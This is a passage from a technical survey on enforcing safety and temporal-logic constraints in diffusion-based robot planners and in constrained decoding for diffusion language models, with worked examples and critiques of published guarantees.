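Their 2023 theorem states that a sampler which satisfies the barrier condition at every waypoint and every step has this property "with almost probability 1". The proof relies on the sampler's random noise to push waypoints out of the unsafe region. If the noise pushes out a waypoint near the boundary with probability $p$ at each step, the waypoint gets out within $j$ steps with probability $1-(1-p)^j$. This formula assumes that the steps are independent and equally likely to succeed, although the noise shrinks towards the end of sampling. It also covers only one waypoint. The plans in their maze test had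 384 waypoints, and if each had an independent 0.1% chance of ending inside the unsafe region, about 32% of plans would contain a violation.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) repair the proof in a revised version of *SafeDiffuser*. The new condition makes waypoints aim for a small distance $\gamma$ beyond the edge:

$$\nabla b(s_t)\cdot u_t+\varepsilon\,(b(s_t)-\gamma)\ge 0,\qquad \gamma\ge|\gamma-b_N|\,e^{-\varepsilon N}.$$

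Here $b_N$ is the waypoint's value in the initial noise, $N$ is the number of denoising steps and $\varepsilon$ sets the speed of the correction. The gap between $b$ and $\gamma$ shrinks exponentially, so the final value is at least $\gamma-|\gamma-b_N|e^{-\varepsilon N}$, which the second inequality makes non-negative. This argument does not rely on favorable noise. In the halving example, aiming for 0.001 outside Passageway is enough, because the waypoint that started at (2, 0.1) is about 0.0006 outside after ten steps.

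Among other assumptions, the theorem requires $b$ to be continuously differentiable. The distance to the edge of the disc is not differentiable at the centre. The function $\lVert s-c\rVert^2-r^2$ is continuously differentiable everywhere, but at the centre its gradient is zero and its value is negative, so no velocity satisfies the condition there. A random waypoint will almost never land exactly on the centre, but the required velocity becomes very large close to it.

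The proof also treats denoising as continuous motion, whereas the sampler takes finite steps. For a convex obstacle such as a disc, finite steps are harmless as long as they aren't too large for the chosen $\alpha$, because the linear constraint underestimates the new value of $b$. For a rule such as "stay in Kitchen", the linear constraint overestimates it. For example, a waypoint on the edge at (4,1) can move sideways to (4.3,1) without breaking the linear constraint, but it ends up 0.04 outside.

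Finally, the guarantee covers waypoints only. Xiao and colleagues leave the motion between them to a lower-level controller with barrier functions of its own.

In the 2023 tests, SafeDiffuser satisfied the constraint almost exactly. A simulated walking robot had to keep its head below a roof, and the constraint value was −9.375 for Diffuser and 0.0 for SafeDiffuser. The task score fell only from 0.346 to 0.312, but each denoising step took 0.183 seconds instead of 0.037. The slowdown was proportionally greater in the maze, where a step took about 0.107 seconds instead of 0.007. The 2025 version gives closed-form solutions, which should make each step faster.

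### Trapped waypoints

Once a waypoint is outside a forbidden region, the barrier stops it from crossing that region, which can leave it on the wrong side. Suppose Passageway is two overlapping discs of radius 0.5, centred at (1.7, 0) and (2.3, 0). Their lower edges meet in a notch at (2, −0.4). Early noise puts the third waypoint below Passageway, and the network then pulls the whole array towards plan B. The waypoint rises into the notch and stops there, because the two barriers together block every upward direction.

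The finished plan contains (1,1), (2, −0.4) and (3,1). All three points are outside Passageway, so the plan passes the check. But the straight line between the first two runs almost exactly through the centre of one of the discs.

Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap, which they define as a waypoint that lies on the boundary and is farther than a set threshold from the previous waypoint. They say that traps don't occur if every forbidden region is convex and any overlapping regions have a convex union. A waypoint pulled against a single disc will usually slide around it, but it could run out of denoising steps before it gets past.

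Enforcing the rule at early denoising steps is questionable because the noising process multiplies the clean coordinates by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}$. At $\bar\alpha_i=0.01$, a waypoint that will finish at (2,1) is at (0.2, 0.1) on average, so whether it lies inside a disc around (2,0) at that step is a poor indication of whether it will finish there.

SafeDiffuser has two variants that let waypoints cross a forbidden region while the array is still noisy. The relaxed version adds to the barrier condition a slack term whose weight falls to zero during sampling. The time-varying version replaces $b\ge0$ with $b\ge\sigma_i$, where $\sigma_i$ starts at or below the waypoint's initial value and reaches zero at the end. However, the designer has to choose a schedule for tightening the constraint, and one that tightens it late leaves the network fewer steps to smooth out the corrections.

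Feng and colleagues compared SafeDiffuser with LTLDoG at avoiding three blocks in the large maze. SafeDiffuser satisfied the rule in 99.4% of its plans, slightly more than either LTLDoG variant, but in only 12.3% of its rollouts. They show an example in which SafeDiffuser's plan is discontinuous, and say that it makes only "local" deviations instead of finding a way around. The formula printed for this test forbids being in all three blocks at once, which is impossible for separate blocks, but Diffuser's low score shows that the test forbade entering any of them.

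The 2025 definition of a trap describes the same defect, and Xiao and colleagues present the two lenient variants, which were already in the 2023 version, as the remedy. Feng and colleagues don't say in the main text of the LTLDoG paper which variant they tested, so their criticism may not apply equally to all three.

*CoBL-Diffusion* (2024) points out a more basic limitation. SafeDiffuser's barrier applies to the denoising process rather than to the robot's motion over time. The condition on one waypoint doesn't involve the next, so it doesn't prevent a jump between them. *CoBL-Diffusion* instead uses barrier functions in the usual way, applying them to the robot's motion over time.

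### Projection to the nearest permitted plan

Projection methods skip the gradual approach. After each denoising step, they replace the array with the closest one in the feasible set $C$, the set of all plans that obey the constraints. Christopher, Cardei and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation*, build on projected diffusion, an earlier method by Christopher, Baek and Fioretto. For trajectories, the sampling step is

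$$\tau^{i-1}=P_C\Big(\tau^i+\kappa_i\,s_\theta(\tau^i,i)+\sqrt{2\kappa_i}\;\epsilon\Big),\qquad P_C(x)=\arg\min_{y\in C}\lVert x-y\rVert^2,$$

where $\kappa_i$ is a step size that shrinks during sampling.

For "always not Passageway", the projection treats each waypoint separately. A waypoint at (2, 0.1) moves up to (2, 0.5), the nearest point on the edge. One at (2, −0.1) moves down to (2, −0.5), so two waypoints that were 0.2 apart end up 1 apart. At (2, 0), every point on the edge is equally close, so the projection has no unique answer.

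Projection can push neighbouring waypoints on a smooth path far apart. Suppose two consecutive waypoints are at (1.9, 0.05) and (2.1, −0.05), about 0.22 apart. Projection moves them to opposite points on the edge of Passageway, 1 apart, and the line between them passes through its centre.

A simple formula gives the projection for a disc, but most constraints need an iterative solver. Christopher and colleagues use the augmented Lagrangian method. If $g(y)\ge0$ measures how badly $y$ violates the constraints, the solver takes gradient steps to reduce

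$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2+\lambda\,g(y)+\frac{\mu}{2}\,g(y)^2.$$

After each round it adds $\mu\,g(y)$ to $\lambda$ and increases $\mu$, so the penalty for violations keeps growing. It stops when $g(y)$ falls below a tolerance or when it reaches an iteration limit, in which case the array it returns may still break the rule. The loop in the published pseudocode has the inequality reversed and would stop immediately at a large violation.

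The method converges to the exact projection if $C$ is convex and contains a point that satisfies every constraint with some margin (Slater's condition). The area outside a disc isn't convex, since (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) are both allowed but the point halfway between them is not. The feasibility guarantee therefore doesn't cover obstacle avoidance for even a single disc.

Christopher and colleagues also prove, for convex $C$, that late in sampling a denoising step starting from a projected array ends, on average, no further from $C$ than one starting from an unprojected array. The corrections eventually become arbitrarily small. This result builds on a theorem that requires the log-density of the data to be "convex", but no probability density over the whole space has a convex log-density. The intended condition is presumably that the negative log-density is convex. In that case, the data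 can't have two separate peaks, which rules out a dataset with some plans passing above Passageway and others below.

The experiments suggest that projection can work well without these conditions. Christopher and colleagues tested teams of robots that had to move between rooms without colliding, a problem with many non-convex constraints. On one type of map, their method succeeded in 100% of cases with three robots, 96% with six and 93% with nine. Two other diffusion planners both succeeded in 60% of cases with three robots, and one of them, MMD, which adds classical search, fell to 45% with nine. On another type of map, projection succeeded every time with up to six robots and in over 95% of cases with nine. These results are strong, but the method still failed in some cases, so the word "certifiably" in the paper's abstract doesn't apply to this task.

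### Why "until" requires a choice

The rule "not Passageway until Kitchen" is harder to enforce than "always not Passageway", because whether a waypoint may enter Passageway depends on the earlier ones. SafeDiffuser's function $b$ takes a single waypoint, so it can't express this. The set of plans that satisfy the rule is a union of alternatives, one for each step $j$ at which the robot might be in Kitchen:

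$$C=\bigcup_{j=0}^{T}C_j,\qquad C_j=\{\tau:\ s_j\in\text{Kitchen},\ \ s_0,\dots,s_{j-1}\notin\text{Passageway}\}.$$

Consider the plan (0,0), (1,1), (2,1), (2.6,0), (2,0), (3,1), (4,0). It violates the rule because it enters Passageway at the fifth point and reaches Kitchen only at the last. One repair is to move the fourth point right by slightly more than 0.4, into Kitchen, which makes the later crossing legal. Another is to move the fifth point 0.5 out of Passageway. The first repair is shorter, so it gives the projection. (The nearest plan exists only if the rule requires a small margin inside Kitchen, because a point exactly on the edge doesn't count as inside.)

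If noise puts the fourth point at (2.4,0) instead, the first repair has length 0.6. The second now has to move both points, but it becomes the shorter one, at 0.51 measured as a distance between whole plans. A sampler that projects at every step could therefore switch between the two repairs as the noise changes. A solver that follows gradients moves downhill from the current array without comparing the repairs, so it may settle on a longer one or get stuck between the two.

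A rule with two "until" operators, like those in LTLDoG's maze tests, has one alternative for every pair of visiting times. With 512 waypoints, there are about 131,000 alternatives.

The automaton lets a program do this search without trying every alternative separately. Squared distance adds up over waypoints, so the program can compute the squared distance from each waypoint to the nearest place with given labels, then find the label sequence with the smallest total that the automaton accepts. For the running rule, it only needs to store the smallest total for reaching *waiting* and *done* at each step. This dynamic programming gives the exact projection for a rule about waypoints. The projection becomes much harder to compute when the plan must also obey speed limits or the robot's dynamics, because moving one waypoint then affects where its neighbours can be. Another option is to choose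 the order by search before sampling begins.

*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) uses a related idea to make neural networks obey logical constraints on discrete outputs. When a constraint allows several values, the feasible set splits into convex pieces, one for each value. CASPER computes an approximate projection onto every piece and keeps the nearest. With several variables, it fixes them one after another, using constraints compiled in advance so that it never reaches a dead end. On 30×30 grids from the video game Warcraft, it produced valid paths every time, while approximate methods did so less than 7% of the time. This result doesn't carry over directly to robot trajectories, which have continuous coordinates and dynamics, but it shows that a program can handle the discrete choice explicitly and still scale.

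### What enforcement does to the distribution of plans

Projection changes the distribution of plans a generator produces, even if every plan it returns obeys the rule. Suppose the third waypoint always has $x=2$ and its height is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so that half of the plans pass through the forbidden disc. Rejection sampling would discard these and leave the rest spread evenly over the permitted heights. Projecting the finished plans would instead move that half onto the disc's edge, where robustness is zero and even a tiny tracking error can break the rule. Enlarging the disc provides a margin, but projection still concentrates plans at the new edge.

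Christopher and colleagues argue for projecting at every step instead of once at the end, partly because the network can then spread the plans out again and adjust neighbouring waypoints. But the network can also undo the projection. Suppose the training data contain plans A and B in equal numbers, and the projection has lifted the third waypoint of plan A to a height of 0.5, leaving its neighbours at zero. At $\bar\alpha_i=0.81$, the probability that this array came from plan B is about 2%, so the network pulls the waypoint back down and the next projection lifts it again. The final plan is (0,0), (1,0), (2, 0.5), (3,0), (4,0), which has the kind of local deviation that Feng and colleagues criticize. At $\bar\alpha_i=0.01$, the same array would be about equally likely to have come from either plan, so an early correction could still move the sampler towards plan B.

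### Denoising as a projection onto familiar plans

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising as Projection*, observe that the denoiser is itself an approximate projection, because it moves a noisy array towards the set of plans that resemble the training data. They use this to improve guidance. Ordinary guidance adds the gradient after denoising. Their method takes the gradient step first, so that denoising can pull the result back towards realistic plans:

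$$x_{i-1}=\frac{\sigma_{i-1}}{\sigma_i}\,x_i+\Big(1-\frac{\sigma_{i-1}}{\sigma_i}\Big)\,\hat\pi_i\big(x_i-\eta\,\nabla f(x_i)\big).$$

Here $f$ is the quantity to minimize, such as negative robustness, $\eta$ is the size of the gradient step, $\sigma_i$ is the noise level and $\hat\pi_i$ is the denoiser's estimate of the clean plan. The formula uses a rescaled array in which noise doesn't shrink the clean coordinates. Unlike LTLDoG-S, the method doesn't differentiate through the network. It also offers one answer to the question of how to keep LTLDoG-S's samples close to realistic trajectories, which Feng and colleagues left for future work.

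If the training data fill a bounded convex set with a density that is neither zero nor infinite anywhere, the denoiser's output differs from the true projection by at most a constant times $\sigma_i$. Zhang and colleagues use this bound to prove that the method converges to the best plan in the set when $f$ is strongly convex. For other smooth objectives, the method approaches a point where small changes within the set bring no first-order improvement. They prove similar results for linear subspaces and, close to the set, for smooth curved surfaces. The proofs assume a perfect denoiser and a deterministic sampler with a particular noise schedule.

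Convexity matters here too, since the average of plan B and its mirror image resembles neither. More importantly, the method projects onto the set of familiar plans but leaves the rule in the objective, so it can converge to a realistic plan that breaks the rule. SafeDiffuser, by contrast, enforces the rule but can return an unrealistic plan.

### Recent methods

Several newer planners replace diffusion with flow matching, which trains a network to predict a velocity that carries noise to data, usually without adding random noise along the way. Barrier functions suit this process better because it already has a velocity for them to correct. In *Safe Flow Matching*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) use barrier functions to keep the whole planned trajectory in safe regions without retraining the model. They tested the method on navigation in the plane and on a seven-joint arm, and report better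 safety and planning performance than other generative planners. *SafeFlowMatcher* (2025) also combines flow matching with control barrier functions. Planners that use flow matching must still choose between alternatives when a rule concerns order.

*Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) constrains the distribution of plans as a whole, again without retraining. Individual plans can violate such a constraint even when it holds on average, so it is weaker than a guarantee for each plan.

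Other methods account for the robot's dynamics when correcting the trajectory. *D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) guides denoising with barrier functions and a second kind of function that draws the robot towards its goal. At every denoising step, it also runs model predictive control, which optimizes a trajectory using a model of how the robot moves. Running the optimizer only at the end can fail if the diffusion model gives it a poor starting point. Sayar and colleagues report better safety and success rates than earlier methods in four simulated scenarios with a robot arm, three of which had moving obstacles. They also tested the planner on a physical arm.

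*Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints* (Jung, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) addresses plans that no safety filter can repair. Its method, JM2D, samples a plan and its correction together. At each denoising step, it completes several copies of the noisy plan and gives more weight to those that work well with a proposed correction. It therefore evaluates finished plans instead of their average. It also needs no gradient, so an exact true-or-false check could in principle supply the weights. The extra copies take more computation. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that joint sampling alone doesn't guarantee a feasible result, so they run one more optimization if the final plan and correction break a constraint.

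## Automata inside samplers of discrete sequences

If a diffusion sampler generates symbols instead of coordinates, an automaton can run inside it with a proof that every output satisfies the formula. Most models of this kind generate text. A masked diffusion model starts from a sequence of masks, which are placeholders for missing symbols. At each denoising step, a neural network uses the sequence to predict the probability of each possible symbol at each masked position. The sampler draws symbols, keeps some and masks the other positions again. The network can use the kept symbols at the next step. No masks remain after the last step.

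Within one step, the sampler draws the symbol at each position independently. If $p_i(v)$ is the predicted probability of symbol $v$ at position $i$, the sequence $v_1,\dots,v_L$ has probability $p_1(v_1)\,p_2(v_2)\cdots p_L(v_L)$. This product form makes exact calculation possible, but independent draws can also combine symbols that are fine separately into an invalid sequence. For example, "1." and ".1" are both numbers, but independent draws can combine them into "..", as Dang and Ermon (2026) point out in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*.

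### A plan with two positions

Suppose a plan has only two positions and three symbols: P for Passageway, K for Kitchen and "blank" for anywhere else. The network predicts probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 at each position, and the rule is "not P until K". Four of the nine possible sequences satisfy it:

| Sequence | Probability | Probability given the rule |
|---|---|---|
| K, P | 0.09 | 21% |
| K, K | 0.09 | 21% |
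| K, blank | 0.12 | 29% |
| blank, K | 0.12 | 29% |

The valid sequences have a total probability of 0.42, and those that start with K have a total probability of 0.30. Exact sampling therefore starts with K 71% of the time (0.30/0.42).

Language models that generate text from left to right often use a simpler method. At each position, they remove the symbols that would break the rule immediately and rescale the other probabilities to sum to 1. Here, this removes P from the first position and leaves K with a probability of 0.3/0.7, or 43%.

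The two results differ because the simpler method ignores what can follow the first symbol. After K, every continuation satisfies the rule, but after a blank the chance of satisfying it is only 30%. Exact sampling multiplies each first symbol's probability by its chance of a valid continuation, which gives 0.3 × 1 for K and 0.4 × 0.3 for a blank.

The simpler method also produces two blanks 33% of the time, and in those plans the robot never reaches Kitchen. A stricter version would force K at the second position if the first was blank. All its plans would satisfy the rule, but still only 43% would start with K.

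### Exact sampling by dynamic programming

Longer plans have too many sequences to list. With three symbols and 512 positions there are $3^{512}$. Dang and Ermon avoid the list by computing one number for each position and automaton state, which is the probability that the remaining symbols lead from that state to acceptance. If $\delta(q,v)$ is the state that follows $q$ after symbol $v$, the calculation runs backwards from the end:

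$$\beta_L(q)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } q \text{ is accepting}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad \beta_{i-1}(q)=\sum_v p_i(v)\,\beta_i(\delta(q,v)).$$

For the two-position plan, the three-state automaton for the rule gives these values:

| Symbols left to read | waiting | done | failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 1 | 0 |

The program then draws symbols from left to right. In state $q$ after $i-1$ symbols, it chooses $v$ with probability

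$$\frac{p_i(v)\,\beta_i(\delta(q,v))}{\beta_{i-1}(q)}.$$

In the product of these fractions over the whole sequence, each $\beta$ in a numerator cancels the $\beta$ in the next fraction's denominator. An accepted sequence therefore has probability $p_1(v_1)\cdots p_L(v_L)/\beta_0(q_0)$, where $q_0$ is the initial state, and every other sequence has probability zero. This is exactly the step's distribution conditioned on satisfying the formula.

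Rejection sampling from the same step would give the same distribution, but dynamic programming needs only a single pass, however rare valid sequences are. That pass can also prove a task impossible. If every symbol has a non-zero probability and $\beta_0(q_0)=0$, no sequence of that length satisfies the formula.

A pass takes time proportional to $L(|S|^2+|E||V|)$, where $|S|$ is the number of automaton states, $|E|$ the number of pairs of states with a direct move between them, and $|V|$ the number of symbols. It must process the positions one after another, which is slow on a graphics processor. Dang and Ermon's faster version first computes the moves over two positions, then four, then eight and so on. It then samples the state in the middle of the sequence and fills in both halves in parallel. This replaces $|S|^2$ with $|S|^3$ but needs only about $\log L$ rounds. In a test on 200 function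 calls, the faster version added 4% to the running time, compared with 114% for the sequential version.

The sampling is exact only if the automaton is deterministic. A nondeterministic automaton can accept the same sequence along several paths, and the method then counts it once for each path. The outputs still satisfy the constraint, but their probabilities are wrong. Dang and Ermon tolerate this error for database queries, where a deterministic automaton would be exponentially larger.

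### Finding the most probable valid sequence

An earlier method by Suresh, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *DINGO*, looks for the single most probable valid sequence. It works forwards and replaces the sum with a maximum:

$$W_i(q)=\max_{q',v:\;\delta(q',v)=q} W_{i-1}(q')\,p_i(v).$$

For each maximum, DINGO stores the previous state and the symbol, so it can trace the best sequence back from the end. It treats positions that the sampler is about to mask again as wildcards. The computation required is proportional to $L|S|(|S|+|V|)$. Suresh and colleagues prove that no valid sequence has a higher probability under the step's predictions than the one DINGO returns. They call the method "distribution-preserving", which is misleading because it returns only the most probable sequence.

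DINGO counts a sequence as "valid" if it could still become acceptable with more symbols. This suits text that a model generates in blocks, but not a plan that has to end. In the two-position example, DINGO would return two blanks, with probability 0.16, because the robot could still reach Kitchen later. A planner would need to consider only sequences that end in an accepting state. "K, blank" and "blank, K" would then tie at 0.12.

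Suresh and colleagues tested DINGO on the base and instruction-tuned versions of two open language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. The models had to write JSON data according to a schema that specifies the fields. The table shows the share of outputs that matched the schema.

| Model | No constraint | Removing immediately invalid symbols | DINGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, base | 57% | 80% | 100% |
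| LLaDA-8B, instruction-tuned | 87% | 78% | 100% |
| Dream-7B, base | 15% | 23% | 100% |
| Dream-7B, instruction-tuned | 85% | 30% | 100% |

Removing invalid symbols made both instruction-tuned models worse. Suresh and colleagues suggest that the removal distorts the distribution and can leave the output unfinished, as with the two blanks. DINGO's theorem doesn't rule out unfinished outputs either, so its 100% is measured rather than proven. DINGO increased the running time by less than 3%.

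### Valid outputs and correct ones

Dang and Ermon tested exact sampling on a wider range of tasks. These are the results for Dream-7B when it drew symbols at random instead of taking the most probable ones:

| Task | Satisfied the constraint without enforcement | Correct without enforcement | Correct with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls (BFCL-Live, JSON) | 31.2% | 22.3% | 69.0% |
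| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | 35.2% | 35.2% | 100% |
| 4×4 Sudoku | 7.6% | 4.7% | 91.9% |
| Database queries | 19.3% | 15.5% | 52.1% |
| Mathematical word problems | 54.6% | 15.0% | 38.0% |

With enforcement, every output satisfied its automaton, but the share of correct outputs depended on how much of the task the automaton covered. In the arithmetic task, the automaton required correct calculations that ended in the target, so every output that satisfied it was a solution. In the word problems, it controlled only where symbolic expressions could appear, and enforcement raised accuracy only from 39.9% to 40.2% when the model took the most probable symbols instead of drawing at random.

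Some of the remaining errors were valid function calls that did the wrong thing. When asked to set an air conditioner to cool mode, the model also set the fan to high and the target temperature to 24. A robot plan can fail in the same way if it satisfies the formula but does something nobody asked for.

### What the exactness covers

Exact sampling at each step is enough to prove the generator claim, that every output satisfies the formula, without analyzing the network. Each step draws a complete valid sequence and keeps some of its symbols, so the kept symbols have at least one valid completion. The last step keeps every symbol, so the output is valid. The proof requires that a valid sequence of the chosen length exists and that the network gives every symbol a non-zero probability.

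The proof doesn't show that valid sequences appear with the right probabilities. Suppose the sampler keeps only the first symbol and then runs the network again. If the first symbol is blank, the network raises the probability of K at the second position from 0.3 to 0.9. Under the model's two-step process, "blank, K" therefore has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Sequences that start with K still have a total probability of 0.30, so they should make up 0.30/0.66, or 45%, of the valid ones. But the sampler has already chosen K as the first symbol 71% of the time, using the old prediction. In this case, the crude method's 43% is closer to the correct share.

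In *Twist, Don't Tilt*, Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues (2026) prove that this bias arises in general when exact steps follow one another, and they derive the correction. After each step, they divide the probability of a valid completion under the new predictions by its probability under the old ones. In the example, this ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3 for a blank start and 1 for K. Multiplying the sampler's odds of 5 to 2 in favour of K by these ratios gives 5 to 6, which is the correct 45% probability for K. Their algorithm, TWISTER, runs several copies of the sampler, weights each by its ratio and resamples from them. More copies bring the result closer to the correct distribution but require more network evaluations.

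This bias disappears if the sampler reveals all the positions in one step. But the model then treats them as independent, so the sampling is exact for a distribution that ignores dependencies between symbols. Dang and Ermon acknowledge that sampling exactly from the full multi-step distribution under a constraint is intractable.

### Rules with too many states

The size of the automaton can still be a problem. If a robot has to visit ten rooms in any order, a deterministic automaton needs a state for each set of rooms already visited, or 1,024 states. Each further room doubles the number. JSON objects raise the same problem because their fields can appear in any order. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves that an automaton for an object with $k$ required fields can need at least $2^k$ states. Earlier exact methods avoided this by fixing the order of the fields.

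DConstrain stores the set of completed fields as a separate value with one bit per field. Before sampling, it compiles general instructions for updating this value. During sampling, it applies them only to states that the sequence can reach, so it no longer has to build every state in advance. In the room example, at most 176 sets are possible after three symbols, though the number can still grow exponentially in a long sequence.

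DConstrain also groups symbols that have the same effect. In the two-position example, P, K and blank all leave the automaton in *done* once it is there, so they would form one group with probability 1. Cao and colleagues prove that their compiled instructions give the same next states as the full rule, and that grouping doesn't change the most probable sequence or the sampling distribution at each step.

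DConstrain was tested on 2,495 function-calling tasks with two newer models, DiffusionGemma and LLaDA2.2. The table shows the share of correct answers. In the runs without a constraint, the prompt allowed the fields in any order.

| Model | No constraint | Fixed field order | Any field order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma | 76.6% | 37.3% | 81.6% |
| LLaDA2.2 | 80.7% | 72.7% | 81.6% |

Every output under either constraint matched the schema, but the fixed order halved DiffusionGemma's accuracy because it excluded correct answers that the model tended to generate. Strictly enforcing a badly chosen rule can therefore give worse results than leaving the model unconstrained.

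When any order was allowed, an optimized version of DINGO could build automata for only 86% of the tasks with DiffusionGemma and 71% with LLaDA2.2, while DConstrain handled all of them. Unconstrained generation was 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast as DConstrain. Cao and colleagues also adapted two methods, LAVE and EPIC, that draw symbols and then check whether a valid completion exists. With DiffusionGemma, LAVE generated 9.5 symbols per second and EPIC 6.3, compared with 104 for DConstrain.

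### Why continuous trajectories are harder

A symbol in a masked model is final once the sampler keeps it, so the automaton can safely use it. A continuous model instead changes every coordinate at every denoising step, which makes the labels of a half-noisy array unreliable estimates of the finished plan's labels. Its network also predicts an average trajectory rather than a probability for each label.

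The last denoising step is a partial exception. If it adds independent Gaussian noise to each waypoint, each label's probability is the share of the Gaussian that lies in its region. Dynamic programming could choose a valid sequence of labels, and the sampler could then draw each waypoint from the matching region. This would be exact for that step but too late to produce a good plan. Suppose the array has converged to plan A, which runs straight through Passageway, and the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. The third waypoint would have to move ten standard deviations to leave Passageway, which would produce the same kind of local deviation that projection can cause.

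A discrete diffusion model could instead generate a sequence of regions, after someone has divided the floor into cells and converted the training trajectories into cell sequences. Within each cell, every basic statement would have to be either true everywhere or false everywhere. The automaton would also have to track the current cell, so that the robot couldn't jump from its starting point to Kitchen in one step. With 100 cells and the three-state automaton, this requires at most 300 combined states, which these methods can easily handle. It is harder to build a controller that can make every permitted move between two cells, from any point in the first, without entering a third.

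The symbols could also be skills, such as "go to Kitchen" or "open the door". This makes the sequences shorter, but a skill doesn't have a single label. "Go to Kitchen" ends in Kitchen, yet the robot might cross Passageway to get there. The designer would have to establish when each skill can start, where it ends and which labels can occur in between. If a skill can take several routes, the automaton may accept the sequence only if all of them obey the rule.

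## Letting a symbolic planner choose the order and diffusion draw the motion

A planner can choose the order of events before it generates any motion. A search over a finite map of the floor finds a sequence of regions that satisfies the formula, and a separate program then finds a path through them. Roboticists used this method for temporal-logic rules years before diffusion planners existed. Some newer systems use a diffusion model to generate the motion.

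### Searching a map of regions

*A Multi-layered Synergistic Approach to Motion Planning with Complex Goals* (Bhatia, Maly and colleagues, 2011) divides the robot's workspace into triangles whose edges follow the outlines of obstacles and labelled regions, so each basic statement is either true throughout a triangle or false throughout it. Each triangle is a state of the map, and moves are possible only between neighbouring triangles. The planner forms the product of this map and the formula's automaton, then looks for the shortest path to an accepting state.

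The rules have to be co-safe, which means a finite stretch of behaviour can satisfy them for good. "Not Passageway until Kitchen" is co-safe because nothing that happens after the first visit to Kitchen can break it.

For this rule, a coarse map with six regions is enough:

- West is everything to the left of x = 1, including the start at (0,0).
- Passageway and Kitchen are the usual discs.
- North and South are the parts of the strip from x = 1 to x = 3 that lie above and below y = 0, outside Passageway.
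- East is everything to the right of x = 3 outside Kitchen.

With three automaton states, the product has 18 pairs. The search finds the path West, North, East, Kitchen, and the automaton's states along it are *waiting*, *waiting*, *waiting*, *done*. The route through South is equally short. Any route that enters Passageway first ends in *failed*.

The robot may be unable to follow this path, so the planner treats it only as a guide. A second layer simulates the robot's motion from its starting state and grows a tree of possible trajectories, mostly in the regions along that path. It also runs the automaton along each branch and returns the first branch that the automaton accepts.

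The two layers exchange information through a feasibility estimate for each pair of automaton state $z$ and region $d$:

$$\rho(z,d)\;\propto\;\frac{\text{coverage}(d)\times\text{volume}(d)}{\text{distance}(z)\times\text{selections}(z,d)}.$$

Coverage measures how much of the region the tree has reached, and distance is the number of automaton transitions left before acceptance. The last term is the number of times the planner has tried to extend the tree from this pair. A move between two pairs has weight $1/(\rho\rho')$.

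Suppose a cabinet leaves a gap in North that is narrower than the robot. If all estimates start at 1, the routes through North and South both cost 3. After repeated failures halve the estimate for North, its route costs 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so the next guide goes through South. Because the estimates can be wrong, the planner also sometimes tries a random path.

Bhatia and colleagues tested the method on simulated cars and other wheeled robots. The map of one workspace with seven labelled regions had 618 triangles. A rule to visit all seven regions in any order needs an automaton with 128 states, so the product has up to 79,104 pairs of triangles and states. A rule to visit them in a fixed order needs only eight states. For rules about order, planning with the triangles was up to three or four times as fast as planning with a map that ignored the regions' shapes. Running times varied a lot, with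 standard deviations about as large as the means. The method can also fail to find a plan in finite time even if one exists.

### Building the map from motions

A search over a fixed map can miss a usable plan if the map doesn't suit the robot. Karaman and Frazzoli (2009), in *Sampling-based Motion Planning with Deterministic µ-Calculus Specifications*, therefore build the finite model from motions that the robot can make. Their algorithm picks a random target state and applies a control input that moves the robot closer to it from the nearest state in the model. It then adds the move and the resulting state to the model. It also does this backwards in time, so the model can contain the loops that a patrol rule needs.

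After each addition, a model checker looks for a path that satisfies the rule. Every move obeys the equations of motion, so the robot model can execute any path the checker finds. Karaman and Frazzoli prove that adding states and moves never invalidates a solution, which lets the checker build on its earlier work. They also prove that the probability of finding a solution approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, provided some solution doesn't need the robot's full control strength and keeps the same labels when shifted slightly. The theorem doesn't bound how long the search takes, and if no solution exists, the algorithm runs forever.

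In one simulation, a system with linear dynamics had to visit two regions repeatedly while avoiding a third. The algorithm found a plan in about 3.5 seconds, after just over 1,000 samples.

Both planners need the robot's equations of motion. A diffusion model can learn from recorded trajectories instead.

### Timed subgoals and diffusion segments

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Trajectory Planning for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, search for subgoals and use diffusion to connect them. "Zero-shot" means that the training trajectories don't come from the tasks in the test. The planner first breaks an STL formula into two kinds of requirement, reaching a region and staying within a condition, with variables for any times that the formula leaves open. "Not Passageway until Kitchen, within 8 steps" becomes:

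- be in Kitchen at step $\lambda$;
- stay outside Passageway from step 0 to step $\lambda$;
- choose $\lambda$ between 0 and 8.

The planner then looks for waypoints and times. It picks a random point in Kitchen, say (4,0), and a small network trained on the same trajectories estimates how long the trip will take. If the estimate is 4 steps, the planner multiplies it by a factor that allows for detours, such as 1.5, and sets $\lambda=6$. If the result were more than 8, it would try other points in Kitchen. In a longer formula, it would also revise earlier choices if these attempts failed.

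Finally, a diffusion model generates a segment of seven states from (0,0) to (4,0). Inpainting fixes the first and last states, and SafeDiffuser's barrier functions keep the states outside Passageway. A task with several subgoals needs several segments, which the planner joins end to end.

Choosing $\lambda$ in advance removes the main difficulty of enforcing "until" during sampling, because the sampler then knows which waypoints must avoid Passageway.

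Liu and colleagues prove that the finished trajectory satisfies the formula if it visits every waypoint on time and meets all the "stay" requirements. Their abstract describes this as a guarantee of STL satisfaction, but the theorem assumes that the diffusion model produces a trajectory that meets these conditions. An exact trace check of each finished plan would test this assumption.

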